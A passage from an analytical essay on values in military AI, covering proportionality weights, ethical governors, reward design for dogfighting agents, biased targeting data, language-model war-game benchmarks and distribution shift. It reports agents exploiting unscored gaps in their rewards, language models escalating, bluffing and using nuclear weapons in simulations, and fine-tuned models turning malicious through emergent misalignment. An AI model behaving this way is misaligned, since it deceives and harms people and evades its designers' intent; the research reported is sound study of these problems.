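Proportionality would be a problem even if nothing unexpected ever happened. Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the weapon that does the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. In his example of the easy problem, the software finds a bomb that would kill only 50 of the 200 children in a school near the target. Arkin's governor searched for weapons and release positions, but it looked up the answer to the hard problem in a table that people had filled in.

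A simple formula shows what such a table has to contain. Let A be a score for the military advantage of a strike, d the number of civilians it is likely to kill on average, and w the amount of advantage needed to justify each death:

- **Permit the strike if A > w × d**

Suppose A is 10 and d is 3.

- With w = 2, the right-hand side is 6, so the formula permits the strike.
- With w = 4, it is 12, so the formula forbids the strike.

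The answer changes when w passes 10/3, or about 3.3. The target and the nearby civilians are the same in both cases, and better intelligence about them wouldn't show which w is correct.

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when no common unit measures both. An engineer can always invent a unit, as this formula does, but then w has meaning only relative to the scale for A. If the staff score targets out of 200 instead of 20, a target that scored 10 now scores 100 and passes easily at w = 4. Setting w therefore constrains very little unless the ministry also sets how to score a bridge or a radio mast. Even then, an officer who wants the strike can raise the score from 10 to 13, and the strike will pass.

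Using d also involves choices that are easy to miss. A value of d = 3 can mean that three people will certainly die or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 30, and a commander might accept one but not the other. And 100 strikes could each pass the test with d = 3, though together they would be likely to kill about 300 civilians.

An army that sets a fixed limit on civilian deaths for a class of target has also set w, the weight it gives each civilian death, for that class, even if nobody wrote it down. The Israeli military reportedly halved its limit for strikes on low-ranking militants, which would have doubled w for those strikes, whatever score it gave a militant.

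People can still compare things that share no unit. Nobody needs a formula to see that destroying a full hospital to kill one sentry is excessive. Less clear-cut cases are harder, as De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) found in *Unreliable Protection*. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts didn't agree. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones. One of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, told CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University, that the missing quantity is a coefficient that turns military value into permitted casualties. This coefficient is roughly 1/w, and he said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

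Unlike the public, though, the experts and officers responded well to the facts that ought to matter. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings, also found that judgements of proportionality responded to relevant facts. These results may mean that trained people largely agree on what should raise or lower the answer, but disagree about what the answer should be. If so, training software on their decisions wouldn't resolve that disagreement. It could produce an average that none of them would defend.

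### The reasonable commander, and who may choose w

The law sets no number for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and relies on a person's judgement instead. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing suggested leaving the relative values to the "reasonable military commander". It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh them differently, and that commanders from different backgrounds wouldn't always agree in close cases. But it expected many cases to be clear to all reasonable commanders. The tribunal's judges set out a similar test in 2003, when they convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

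This standard allows a range of values for w. Suppose reasonable commanders would choose values between 2 and 4. If the strike would kill two civilians, all of them would permit it, because even the strictest requires an advantage of only 8. If it would kill six, all of them would refuse, because even the most lenient requires 12. If it would kill three, the answer depends on who is in command, and the law can accept either decision. When a program uses a fixed w, whoever set the value has already exercised this discretion, perhaps months earlier and without seeing the target, and a court would have to decide whether that choice was reasonable.

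Each candidate for deciding what a civilian's life is worth has a drawback. The engineer has no authority to decide it. The operator can see the scene, but two operators watching neighbouring streets might choose different values. The commander already carries the legal duty and knows best what the strike would achieve, but is also under pressure to win. A ministry could apply one value everywhere and answer to voters for it, but it would have a reason to keep the value secret, since an enemy who knew it could work out how many civilians to keep near a target. The civilians who bear the risk have no say under any of these arrangements.

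A reasonable compromise might be for the government to set a minimum value of w that commanders can raise but not lower, and for a person to decide the cases in the middle. A weapon that has lost contact with its operators would have to hold fire in those cases, which amounts to giving it the strictest value in the range. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute draws a different lesson from the experiment. He told CFHU that because experts can't agree on a number, the law should focus on what an armed force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates afterwards.

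A system may behave as if it had a value of w even if nobody chose one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three language models, all since superseded, through 90 simulated crises. On average, Gemini-2.5 tolerated 17.6 simulated civilian casualties and LLaMA-3.1 tolerated 28.4. Across the three models, the average rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in one. These figures aren't values of w, because they don't account for what each strike would achieve. But a ministry that picked one model over another for its speed or price could change how much civilian harm its software would tolerate.

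### Can rules capture moral judgement at all?

Purves and colleagues have a more general objection. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on his own blog, John Danaher sets it out as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of rules stated in advance can capture it.
2. Moral judgement isn't codifiable.
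3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

The best-known support for the second premise comes from the philosopher John McDowell. He wrote in 1979 that, however subtle the code, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, the fact that a man is running towards a checkpoint is normally a reason to fear him, but it is a reason to help him if he is carrying a bleeding child. Purves and colleagues add that even philosophers who favour rules expect people to use judgement in applying them. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought every rule of conduct needed exceptions.

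They present this as an objection in principle, which would hold for every future machine. Danaher doubts that anyone can be so sure, and he mainly attacks the first premise. A programmer can give a machine thousands of examples and let it find the pattern, without stating any moral principle. This reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because learning systems have since become fluent in languages without anyone fully writing down the rules for them.

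Much depends on what counts as a rule. If the billions of numbers inside a trained system count as rules, McDowell's examples don't show that judgement is beyond them, because he had in mind codes that a person could draw up and read. If the numbers don't count, a machine may not need rules, and the first premise fails. The argument is therefore at its best against systems like the ethical governor, when somebody proposes that a list of constraints could replace a person's judgement entirely. (Arkin kept people involved through the rules of engagement and the override.)

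Learning avoids the objection, but Schieman points out that a machine trained on lawful attacks would at best learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could be confident about how close. Unlike the written ban, which has no exceptions, the learned rule might have some that no one discovers until the machine acts on them.

McDowell's claim is also not enough to support a conclusion about weapons. Even if cases where the rules fail are bound to turn up, it matters whether they turn up once in ten attacks or once in ten thousand.

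### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues recognise this gap and address it with a separate argument. They distinguish moral mistakes from mistakes of fact (taking a tractor for a rocket launcher) and mistakes of execution (firing too late). They accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than a person. Danaher illustrates the difficulty this creates by comparing a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that can't respond to moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It seems odd to insist on using the soldier.

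They answer that it matters why someone kills, as well as whom. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows all the rules but is unmoved by the reasons behind them. Armies can't screen out every such recruit, but a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would disturb most people, even if those soldiers behaved well. Thinkers in the just war tradition, which concerns when and how it is right to fight, have long called for right intentions as well as right actions. A machine can't meet that demand because it has no intentions of its own.

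Better engineering can't answer this argument, because it applies even to a program that follows perfect rules perfectly. But the argument isn't enough to justify a ban. Purves and colleagues say that the lack of moral reasons counts against using such weapons without settling the question, and that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. This seems right, since a family living near the target has more interest in the 20 and the 5 than in whether whoever fires acts for moral reasons. The argument may be stronger when applied to the soldiers under attack. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to enemies who can weigh moral reasons.

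### Which morality would the program contain?

Someone who thinks morality can be codified still has to choose a moral theory. Bellaby (2021) goes through the usual candidates in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* A program based on Kant would contain absolute prohibitions. A utilitarian program would add up gains and losses. One based on the philosopher W. D. Ross would contain several duties, including a duty not to harm, each of which could be overridden by a stronger duty.

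Suppose that massacring a village would frighten an enemy government into ending a war a month early and save 10,000 lives. A utilitarian program that relied on this forecast could permit the massacre, whereas a Kantian one would forbid it however many lives it would save. If the program used Ross's duties, its answer would depend on how the programmer had ranked them. But Ross thought a person could judge which duty mattered most only after studying the situation, and that even then the judgement would be only a considered opinion.

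Arkin encodes the law of war and the rules of engagement instead. States with very different philosophies have accepted the law, and it settles the case of the village, because deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. But Bellaby doubts that even this large body of law is detailed enough for a program. The theories also still disagree wherever the law leaves a decision open. In the formula above, d counts only civilians, as the law does. A strict utilitarian would also count the enemy soldiers who would die, and would get a different answer for the same strike.

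### Does a machine only have to do better than soldiers?

Arkin's main reply to all these difficulties is that soldiers have them too. In his counterpoint to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he calls the current number of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He says no robot will ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but argues that it only has to follow the law more reliably than people do. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted hitting a civilian or damaging civilian property when it wasn't necessary. He argues that a robot wouldn't act out of anger or fear for its life, and that it could take in more information faster. It could also avoid the mistake the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have made, of seeing only what they expected to see.

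This is a better standard than perfection, which no human army meets either. Whether machines can meet it is a question of evidence, as Arkin accepts. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the gains are real, and he wouldn't oppose a ban if the gains prove unachievable.

A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers can still make more errors, because it can attack more often. If soldiers make 100 attacks and 20 per cent go wrong, there are 20 wrongful attacks. If the machine's speed lets an army make 1,000 attacks and 5 per cent go wrong, there are 50. Machine errors may also come in clusters, because a thousand drones with the same software share the same faults, while a thousand soldiers are unlikely to misread a scene in the same way.

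Arkin also seems to compare robots with a weak alternative. A frightened infantryman may shoot because he thinks he is about to die, but a drone's remote pilot doesn't face that danger and can have the same sensors as the robot. For many missions, the fair comparison is between a machine that decides alone and a person with the same equipment. No public trial seems to have compared the two on the same targets.

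Schieman takes Arkin's moral case seriously but thinks it undervalues soldiers' understanding of the law. With rare exceptions, even soldiers who break the law understand what it requires. Schwarz and Renic (2025) likewise argue that a machine's lack of human understanding matters even though soldiers are flawed. A soldier's understanding matters less to the victim than to the army, which can train and punish soldiers because they know what they did.

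### Narrower missions and cautious rules

Another reply is to avoid the hard cases by limiting where the machine works. Arkin calls this "bounded morality". The robot needs to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for, and Arkin would keep it out of counter-insurgencies, where it would encounter more civilians. Robert Sparrow, otherwise a critic of these weapons, grants in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that in submarine warfare or attacks on air defences the only possible targets may be military.

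The reply largely succeeds for such missions. If there are no civilians within range, d is zero, and nobody has to choose w. But a person must still judge whether the mission is that simple, and keep judging as things change. The Patriot battery in Kuwait had a narrow task and still shot down a Tornado. Two of Arkin's examples are doubtful. One is clearing rooms, which may contain families or soldiers trying to surrender. The other is guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where a gun that treated everyone crossing as an attacker would have fired on the North Korean soldier who defected at Panmunjom in 2017.

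Engineers can also program the weapon to hold fire whenever its assessment is uncertain. This is less risky for an unmanned system than for a soldier, and with many gaps in the rules, the army would lose a target instead of killing civilians. But it works only if the software detects the uncertainty. The database entry for the school in Minab was wrong, but nothing about it looked doubtful. Holding fire can also get people killed, for example when the weapon is supposed to stop a missile headed for a city. And an enemy who learned that the drone spares anyone near a white cloth would start using white cloths for protection. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is illegal, but it would put pressure on commanders to make the software less cautious.

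### Soldiers follow rules too

Armies issue rules of engagement, drill soldiers in them and punish those who break them, so soldiers don't have to work out morality from scratch. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that sending a robot to fight isn't very different from sending a soldier, and that law and morality are similar enough in structure for machines to administer both. He is right that much military judgement takes place before the battle, and that armies limit discretion on purpose, since a sentry who improvises can be as dangerous as one who follows a bad rule.

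But people write those rules for readers who will fill in what they leave out. Schieman tells his young son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are hurting you", and he struggles to state all the exceptions. He expects his children to learn the rest as they grow up. The phrase "strictly necessary" would cover the exceptions only for someone who already knows what is necessary.

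Schieman also distinguishes following a rule from acting in line with it. Someone typing at a desk with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that requires shoes, but isn't following it, because the rule has no influence on what they do. Commanders may reasonably reply that they want compliance and don't mind how they get it. He has some sympathy with this, but worries about new situations, where past compliance is a poor guide to future behaviour unless the rule itself was producing the compliance.

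The ethical governor does somewhat better on this point than a system trained only on examples, because its stored rules determine whether the weapon fires. But it lacks the knowledge a soldier brings to the same rules. An officer can give a platoon one page of rules because its members already know what a funeral is, why people run towards a wounded child, and when to call and ask.

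## What values do trained systems acquire that nobody wrote down?

Engineers who can't write down everything a soldier knows about funerals can train a program instead. They give it examples to imitate or a score to raise, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it does well. Nobody wrote the resulting behaviour, and people can seldom work it out from the numbers. It can include priorities the engineers never meant to teach, because they left something out of the score or because the examples reflect somebody's earlier judgement.

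### A score in place of a rule

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Training makes the behaviour that earns the most reward more likely, so the total reward is the objective function.

Suppose engineers train an agent for dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. It gains one point for shooting down the opponent, loses one if the opponent shoots it down, and gets nothing for any other result. In these invented figures, it has two tactics:

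| Tactic | Wins | Loses | Collides | Draws | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack head-on | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Chase from behind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 15% | 0.65 |

Training favours the head-on attack, although one in 20 ends in a collision. Nobody decided that collisions were acceptable, but they score the same as draws.

An engineer could subtract c points for each collision. The head-on attack would then earn 0.75 − 0.05c on average, which is less than 0.65 only when c > 2. Making a collision as bad as being shot down (c = 1) wouldn't change the agent's tactics. Even a large penalty only weighs collisions against other outcomes, whereas an air force's safety rules forbid the manoeuvres that cause them.

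Designers try to close such gaps. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its agent the final reward only if a missile brings down the opponent, and nothing for ramming it. But another part of the reward increases as the agent gets closer to the opponent, so the agent still has some incentive to fly toward a collision.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to escape, rewarding it only for surviving and staying inside the area. The agent can still fire, and it may learn to do so even though kills bring no reward, because killing its pursuer makes it more likely to survive.

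(A widely repeated story from 2023, in which a drone attacked its own operator for keeping it from its targets, was a US Air Force colonel's thought experiment.)

### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which eight teams trained agents to fly simulated F-16s, and the winner met a human pilot in August 2020. The organisers' paper, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), explains that an agent learns little from a reward that comes only at the end of a fight, so engineers often add rewards for moves that experts consider good. The paper warns that these extra rewards can encourage behaviour that nobody intended.

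The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a small company. It had trained for about five weeks in billions of simulated fights against a league of 102 other agents, many of which had different rewards, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Against the other teams' agents, it scored 213 kills and was killed 16 times, the Center for Public Integrity reported. It then beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights.

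Falco won largely by flying straight at its opponent and firing first. Pilots rarely attempt this difficult shot, and Falco learned it without being taught, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute, which entered a rival team. US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire the gun from an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 is nose to nose. The simulation contained neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". But Banger had spent his career building habits around those limits, and he said the agent exploited his reluctance to risk a collision.

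The limits exist because both pilots are supposed to land safely after training. They wouldn't apply in real combat, and Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy. Falco's behavior therefore doesn't show that it had learned to be ruthless. Its score didn't include the pilots' safety, so that purpose couldn't affect what it learned. A third limit, the minimum altitude, did matter in the contest. Heron's agents at first broke it in almost half of their defensive fights, and the company worked on this until Falco stayed above it in the final.

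The result is weaker evidence about whether Falco would win a real fight. The agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, and its "gun" was a narrow cone that did damage whenever the opponent was inside it. Javorsek himself suspected that the agent might have been exploiting some "weird digital artifact" of the simulation, The Next Web reported.

### Adding the rules for real flights

Missing rules matter more when there are people in both aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, first flew learning agents in December 2022 in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the programme's simulations at first had no rule about how "not to break the airplane"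 by overloading it, and that the team added one before the live flights.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include these dogfights. At 1,200 miles per hour, the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, four times the minimum distance in the training rules. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

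According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the software included "safety trips", code meant to prevent collisions, keep the aircraft within its flight limits and restrict the use of weapons. A speaker in DARPA's video said the campaign broke no training rules, and described those rules as codifying "airman safety and ethical norms".

One way to add such a norm is to put a filter between the learned controller and the aircraft, much as Arkin's governor sits between a robot's controller and its weapons. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this on a simulated X-62A. In the simplest version of the method, h is the distance to the other aircraft minus the minimum safe distance, and the filter enforces a limit:

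- **Closing speed ≤ k × h**

With k = 0.5 per second and a minimum of 500 feet, the aircraft may close at up to 1,000 feet per second when it is 2,500 feet away. At 700 feet the limit is 100 feet per second, and at 500 feet it is zero. The filter changes the controller's command only when that command would break the limit. The full method also accounts for how sharply the aircraft can turn. Its mathematical guarantee holds only for a simplified aircraft model, so the researchers used simulation to check the method on the more detailed X-62A model.

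The filter doesn't change the learned behaviour, so if someone disconnects the filter or sets the minimum distance to zero, the controller can fly as close as before. Penalising close passes during training would change the learned behaviour but wouldn't guarantee a minimum distance. A cautious team would probably use both the filter and the penalty.

A minimum distance is an unusually easy norm to encode because instruments can measure it. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that air combat is in some ways simpler than driving, since physics limits what can happen and a child is unlikely to run out in front of the aircraft. So success with collision rules is weak evidence that engineers could add a rule about surrender in the same way.

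The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), and a successor programme, AIR, is developing software for fights beyond visual range. Officials have never released the win-loss record of the 2023 dogfights, citing national security. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

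### Who counts as a combatant in the training data?

Software may learn whom to label a combatant from decisions made years before it was written. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a targeting program on those records. But an engineer who did might have no reason to question the "combatant" labels.

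Testing wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men in a test set are labelled as combatants, but 100 of those 500 were civilians included under a broad counting rule. A classifier that reproduces every label scores 100 per cent, although one in five of the men it marks as combatants is a civilian. Training on more records of the same kind would make the classifier better at repeating the mistake. Only a separate check on who the men were would reveal it.

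Something similar may have happened with Lavender. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the program had learned to flag people like civil defence workers before any commander set a threshold. Raising the threshold would have shortened the list but might not have removed these workers, since some would closely resemble the training examples. The Israeli military disputes the investigation's account and hasn't released the data that could settle the question.

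Indirect signs can be misleading even when the labels are right. The same investigation quoted a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which gave frequent changes of phone or address as examples of features that could raise a person's score. In peacetime these may point to someone in hiding, but during a bombing campaign hundreds of thousands of ordinary people move house, and many lose or share phones. The program's numbers would stay the same while their meaning changed. This is one of several ways a system can drift from its original purpose.

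### What studies of bias have measured

The best-known measurements come from civilian software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A single accuracy figure can hide such a gap. If 90 per cent of a test set comes from a region where a classifier is right 97 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent from a region where it is right 77 per cent of the time, its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A ministry that sees only the overall figure may deploy the system in the second region without knowing that it is less accurate there.

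Studies of military AI have mostly extrapolated from civilian cases like these. Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how assumptions about gender can enter military systems through their data and design. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, makes a broader argument that also covers characteristics such as race. Weapons could plausibly acquire bias in the same way, especially where "man of fighting age" is used as a proxy for "fighter". But no one seems to have published error rates by sex, age or ethnicity for a targeting system in use, and the armed forces that could do so keep the data secret.

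More varied footage can make a classifier equally accurate in both regions, but it can't correct a bad definition of a combatant, because the classifier can apply that definition equally well to everybody.

### Language models as commanders

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, or on written principles such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a railway station. But if someone asks the model to command a country's forces, it will choose targets, and researchers can count its choices.

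In an influential early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old, so the findings matter mainly as history.

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute adapted the design for an October 2025 benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. The simulations were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East in equal numbers, with everything else the same. Every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing a hospital.

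Four measures summarised the results:

- civilian strikes per run, on targets such as hospitals and refugee camps
- dual-use strikes per run, on targets such as bridges and power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians
- the average number of simulated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike
- the average, across runs, of the worst such strike in each run

The first measure tests distinction. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so a high count there is only a reason to look more closely.

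| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The only statistically reliable difference in civilian strikes per run was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models didn't differ reliably in dual-use strikes. LLaMA-3.1 also tolerated more harm than GPT-4o, both on average and in its worst strikes.

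Average casualties per strike understate the gap between the models, because LLaMA-3.1 also ordered more strikes. It averaged 28.4 casualties per strike over roughly 21 civilian and dual-use strikes per run, or about 590 simulated casualties, compared with about 280 for Gemini-2.5. But even LLaMA-3.1 rarely chose such targets, since the six countries could take up to 252 actions per run (three each over 14 turns).

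Region made less difference than the choice of model. Gemini-2.5 ordered 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 ordered 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, but most other regional comparisons showed no reliable difference. With ten runs per model in each region, the benchmark could easily have missed a moderate bias. It also used invented countries, so it couldn't show whether a model would treat a real country or ethnic group differently.

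Drinkall treats the casualty numbers with caution because each is an average from three historical attacks. A strike on a hospital therefore always counts as 210 casualties, whatever the hospital's size or the time of day. He also thinks the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, because half of the 30 options were strikes. This weakens any claim about how violent the models are, but it weakens the comparison between them less, since all three had the same menu.

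### Nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then sent a public signal and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

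In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way to its opponent or surrendered, even when it was losing badly. They also bluffed without being told to.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. An inspector can read the drone's threshold in its settings file, but has to estimate a language model's tolerance for risk from its behaviour, and that estimate may hold only under the test conditions.

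The models in Payne's games didn't act on the human taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no country has broken since 1945. They may not share it, but there are other possible explanations. They were trained on a great deal of strategic theory and fiction in which crises escalate, so when asked to play a leader in a nuclear crisis, they may behave as those texts suggest a leader would. Human players also do things in games that they wouldn't do in office. Telling these explanations apart would take many variations of the game, including some in which backing down was clearly the best move.

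### From the game to the headquarters

An armed force is unlikely to let a language model run a country. The reported uses, such as helping to screen data for analysts in the war with Iran, are narrower. A tendency to bomb power stations in a game might not affect how a model summarises intercepted messages. It could affect which targets the model ranks highest, but neither Drinkall nor Payne tested that.

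A model used in a headquarters would probably also differ from the public version. A supplier may have trained it further on military documents, and staff would give it the rules of engagement, maps and legal advice that the simulated leaders lacked. Those changes could make it more careful or less careful. Drinkall thinks it plausible that some tendencies would survive retraining, but he didn't test a military version.

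A general-purpose model's behavior in a war game becomes an embedded value, in the sense that applies to the drone, when a ministry adopts the model to choose targets. This is true whether or not anybody at the ministry has measured how the model tends to behave. Until then, the behavior isn't an embedded value in that sense, because nobody designed the model to choose targets.

People would also review the model's suggestions before a weapon was used. They might reject most of the bad ones, or approve them in 20 seconds each. Simulations in which software plays every part can't show which would happen. A more useful experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare the targets they approve.

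## Why are values harder to control in a system that keeps changing?

An experiment that gave officers a language model's advice would test one version of the model, in one setting. By the time a ministry read the results, the supplier might have retrained the model, or the army might have taken it to a different war. People tend to call all such changes "drift", or say that the AI "keeps learning". But at least four different things can change, and different people control them:

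| | What changes | Who authorises the change | Does the earlier review still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model in new surroundings | The places, people and objects around it | Usually a commander, sometimes nobody | Only if it covered those surroundings |
| A model retrained between versions | The model's internal numbers, all at once | The supplier or the office that buys the system | For the old version only |
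| A system that learns in the field | Its internal numbers, a little at a time | Whoever switched the learning on | Until the first update, unless it also covered the learning |
| An agent that builds up context | The text it works from | Often nobody in particular | For a fresh start, but perhaps not after weeks of work |

An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task in many steps. Its context is the text it works from, such as its instructions, messages from staff and notes on earlier steps.

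### The same classifier on a quieter road

The share of hostile traffic, which the officer's written requirement left out, still matters after delivery. Suppose the drone's classifier finds 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. A brigade uses it near the front, where 20 per cent of vehicles are hostile, and then on a supply road far behind the lines, where 1 per cent are. These are the results for 10,000 vehicles on each road:

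| | Near the front | Supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles | 2,000 | 100 |
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 160 | 198 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are hostile | 92% | 32% |

With the code and threshold unchanged, if the drone attacked everything it flagged, it would hit one civilian vehicle for every 12 hostile ones near the front, but about two civilian vehicles for every hostile one on the supply road. A commander who accepted the first ratio hasn't agreed to the second, which means hitting about 25 times as many civilian vehicles for each hostile one.

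The classifier has the same error rates on both roads. It flags 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 47.5. Near the front, this raises the odds from 1:4 to about 12:1, which means about 92 per cent of flagged vehicles are hostile. On the supply road, it raises them from 1:99 to only about 1:2. To reach 92 per cent on the supply road, the classifier would have to flag only one civilian vehicle in about 1,200, instead of one in 50, and still flag 95 per cent of the hostile ones.

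The error rates may change too. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those people use it in, also includes changes in how things look. If the civilian trucks on the supply road were more battered and the classifier wrongly flagged 4 per cent of them, only 19 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be hostile. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain was enough to blur the camera of a small attack drone and send the drone off course for about 20 minutes, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

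The brigade commander authorises the move to the supply road but probably doesn't think of it as changing the drone. If the enemy withdraws or refugees come home, the share of hostile vehicles falls without the commander deciding anything. The legal review may not help, because lawyers who approved the drone for "vehicles in open terrain" could have had either road in mind.

Ukraine's defence ministry had this problem early in the war. A team called Avengers had trained models to track Russian equipment in footage from fixed cameras along major roads. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the models became less useful after Russian forces retreated from the north and their equipment no longer moved freely in most areas. The team turned to drone footage, where angles, resolution and object sizes varied, and had to build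 new training data.

### Retraining between versions

Retraining is the obvious fix for a model that no longer suits the conditions it operates in, but it can also change the balance between the model's two kinds of error. Suppose the drone's supplier delivers a new version that finds 98 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of civilian ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy rises from 96.5 to 97.5 per cent, so the supplier can honestly call it an improvement. But for every 10,000 vehicles on the supply road, the new version finds three more hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 99 more civilian ones.

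Retraining a language model can change behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with the new data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, perhaps to teach it an army's terminology. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

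Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking training data, had slightly more effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers only rewarded a model for wrong answers, without giving it bad examples to copy.

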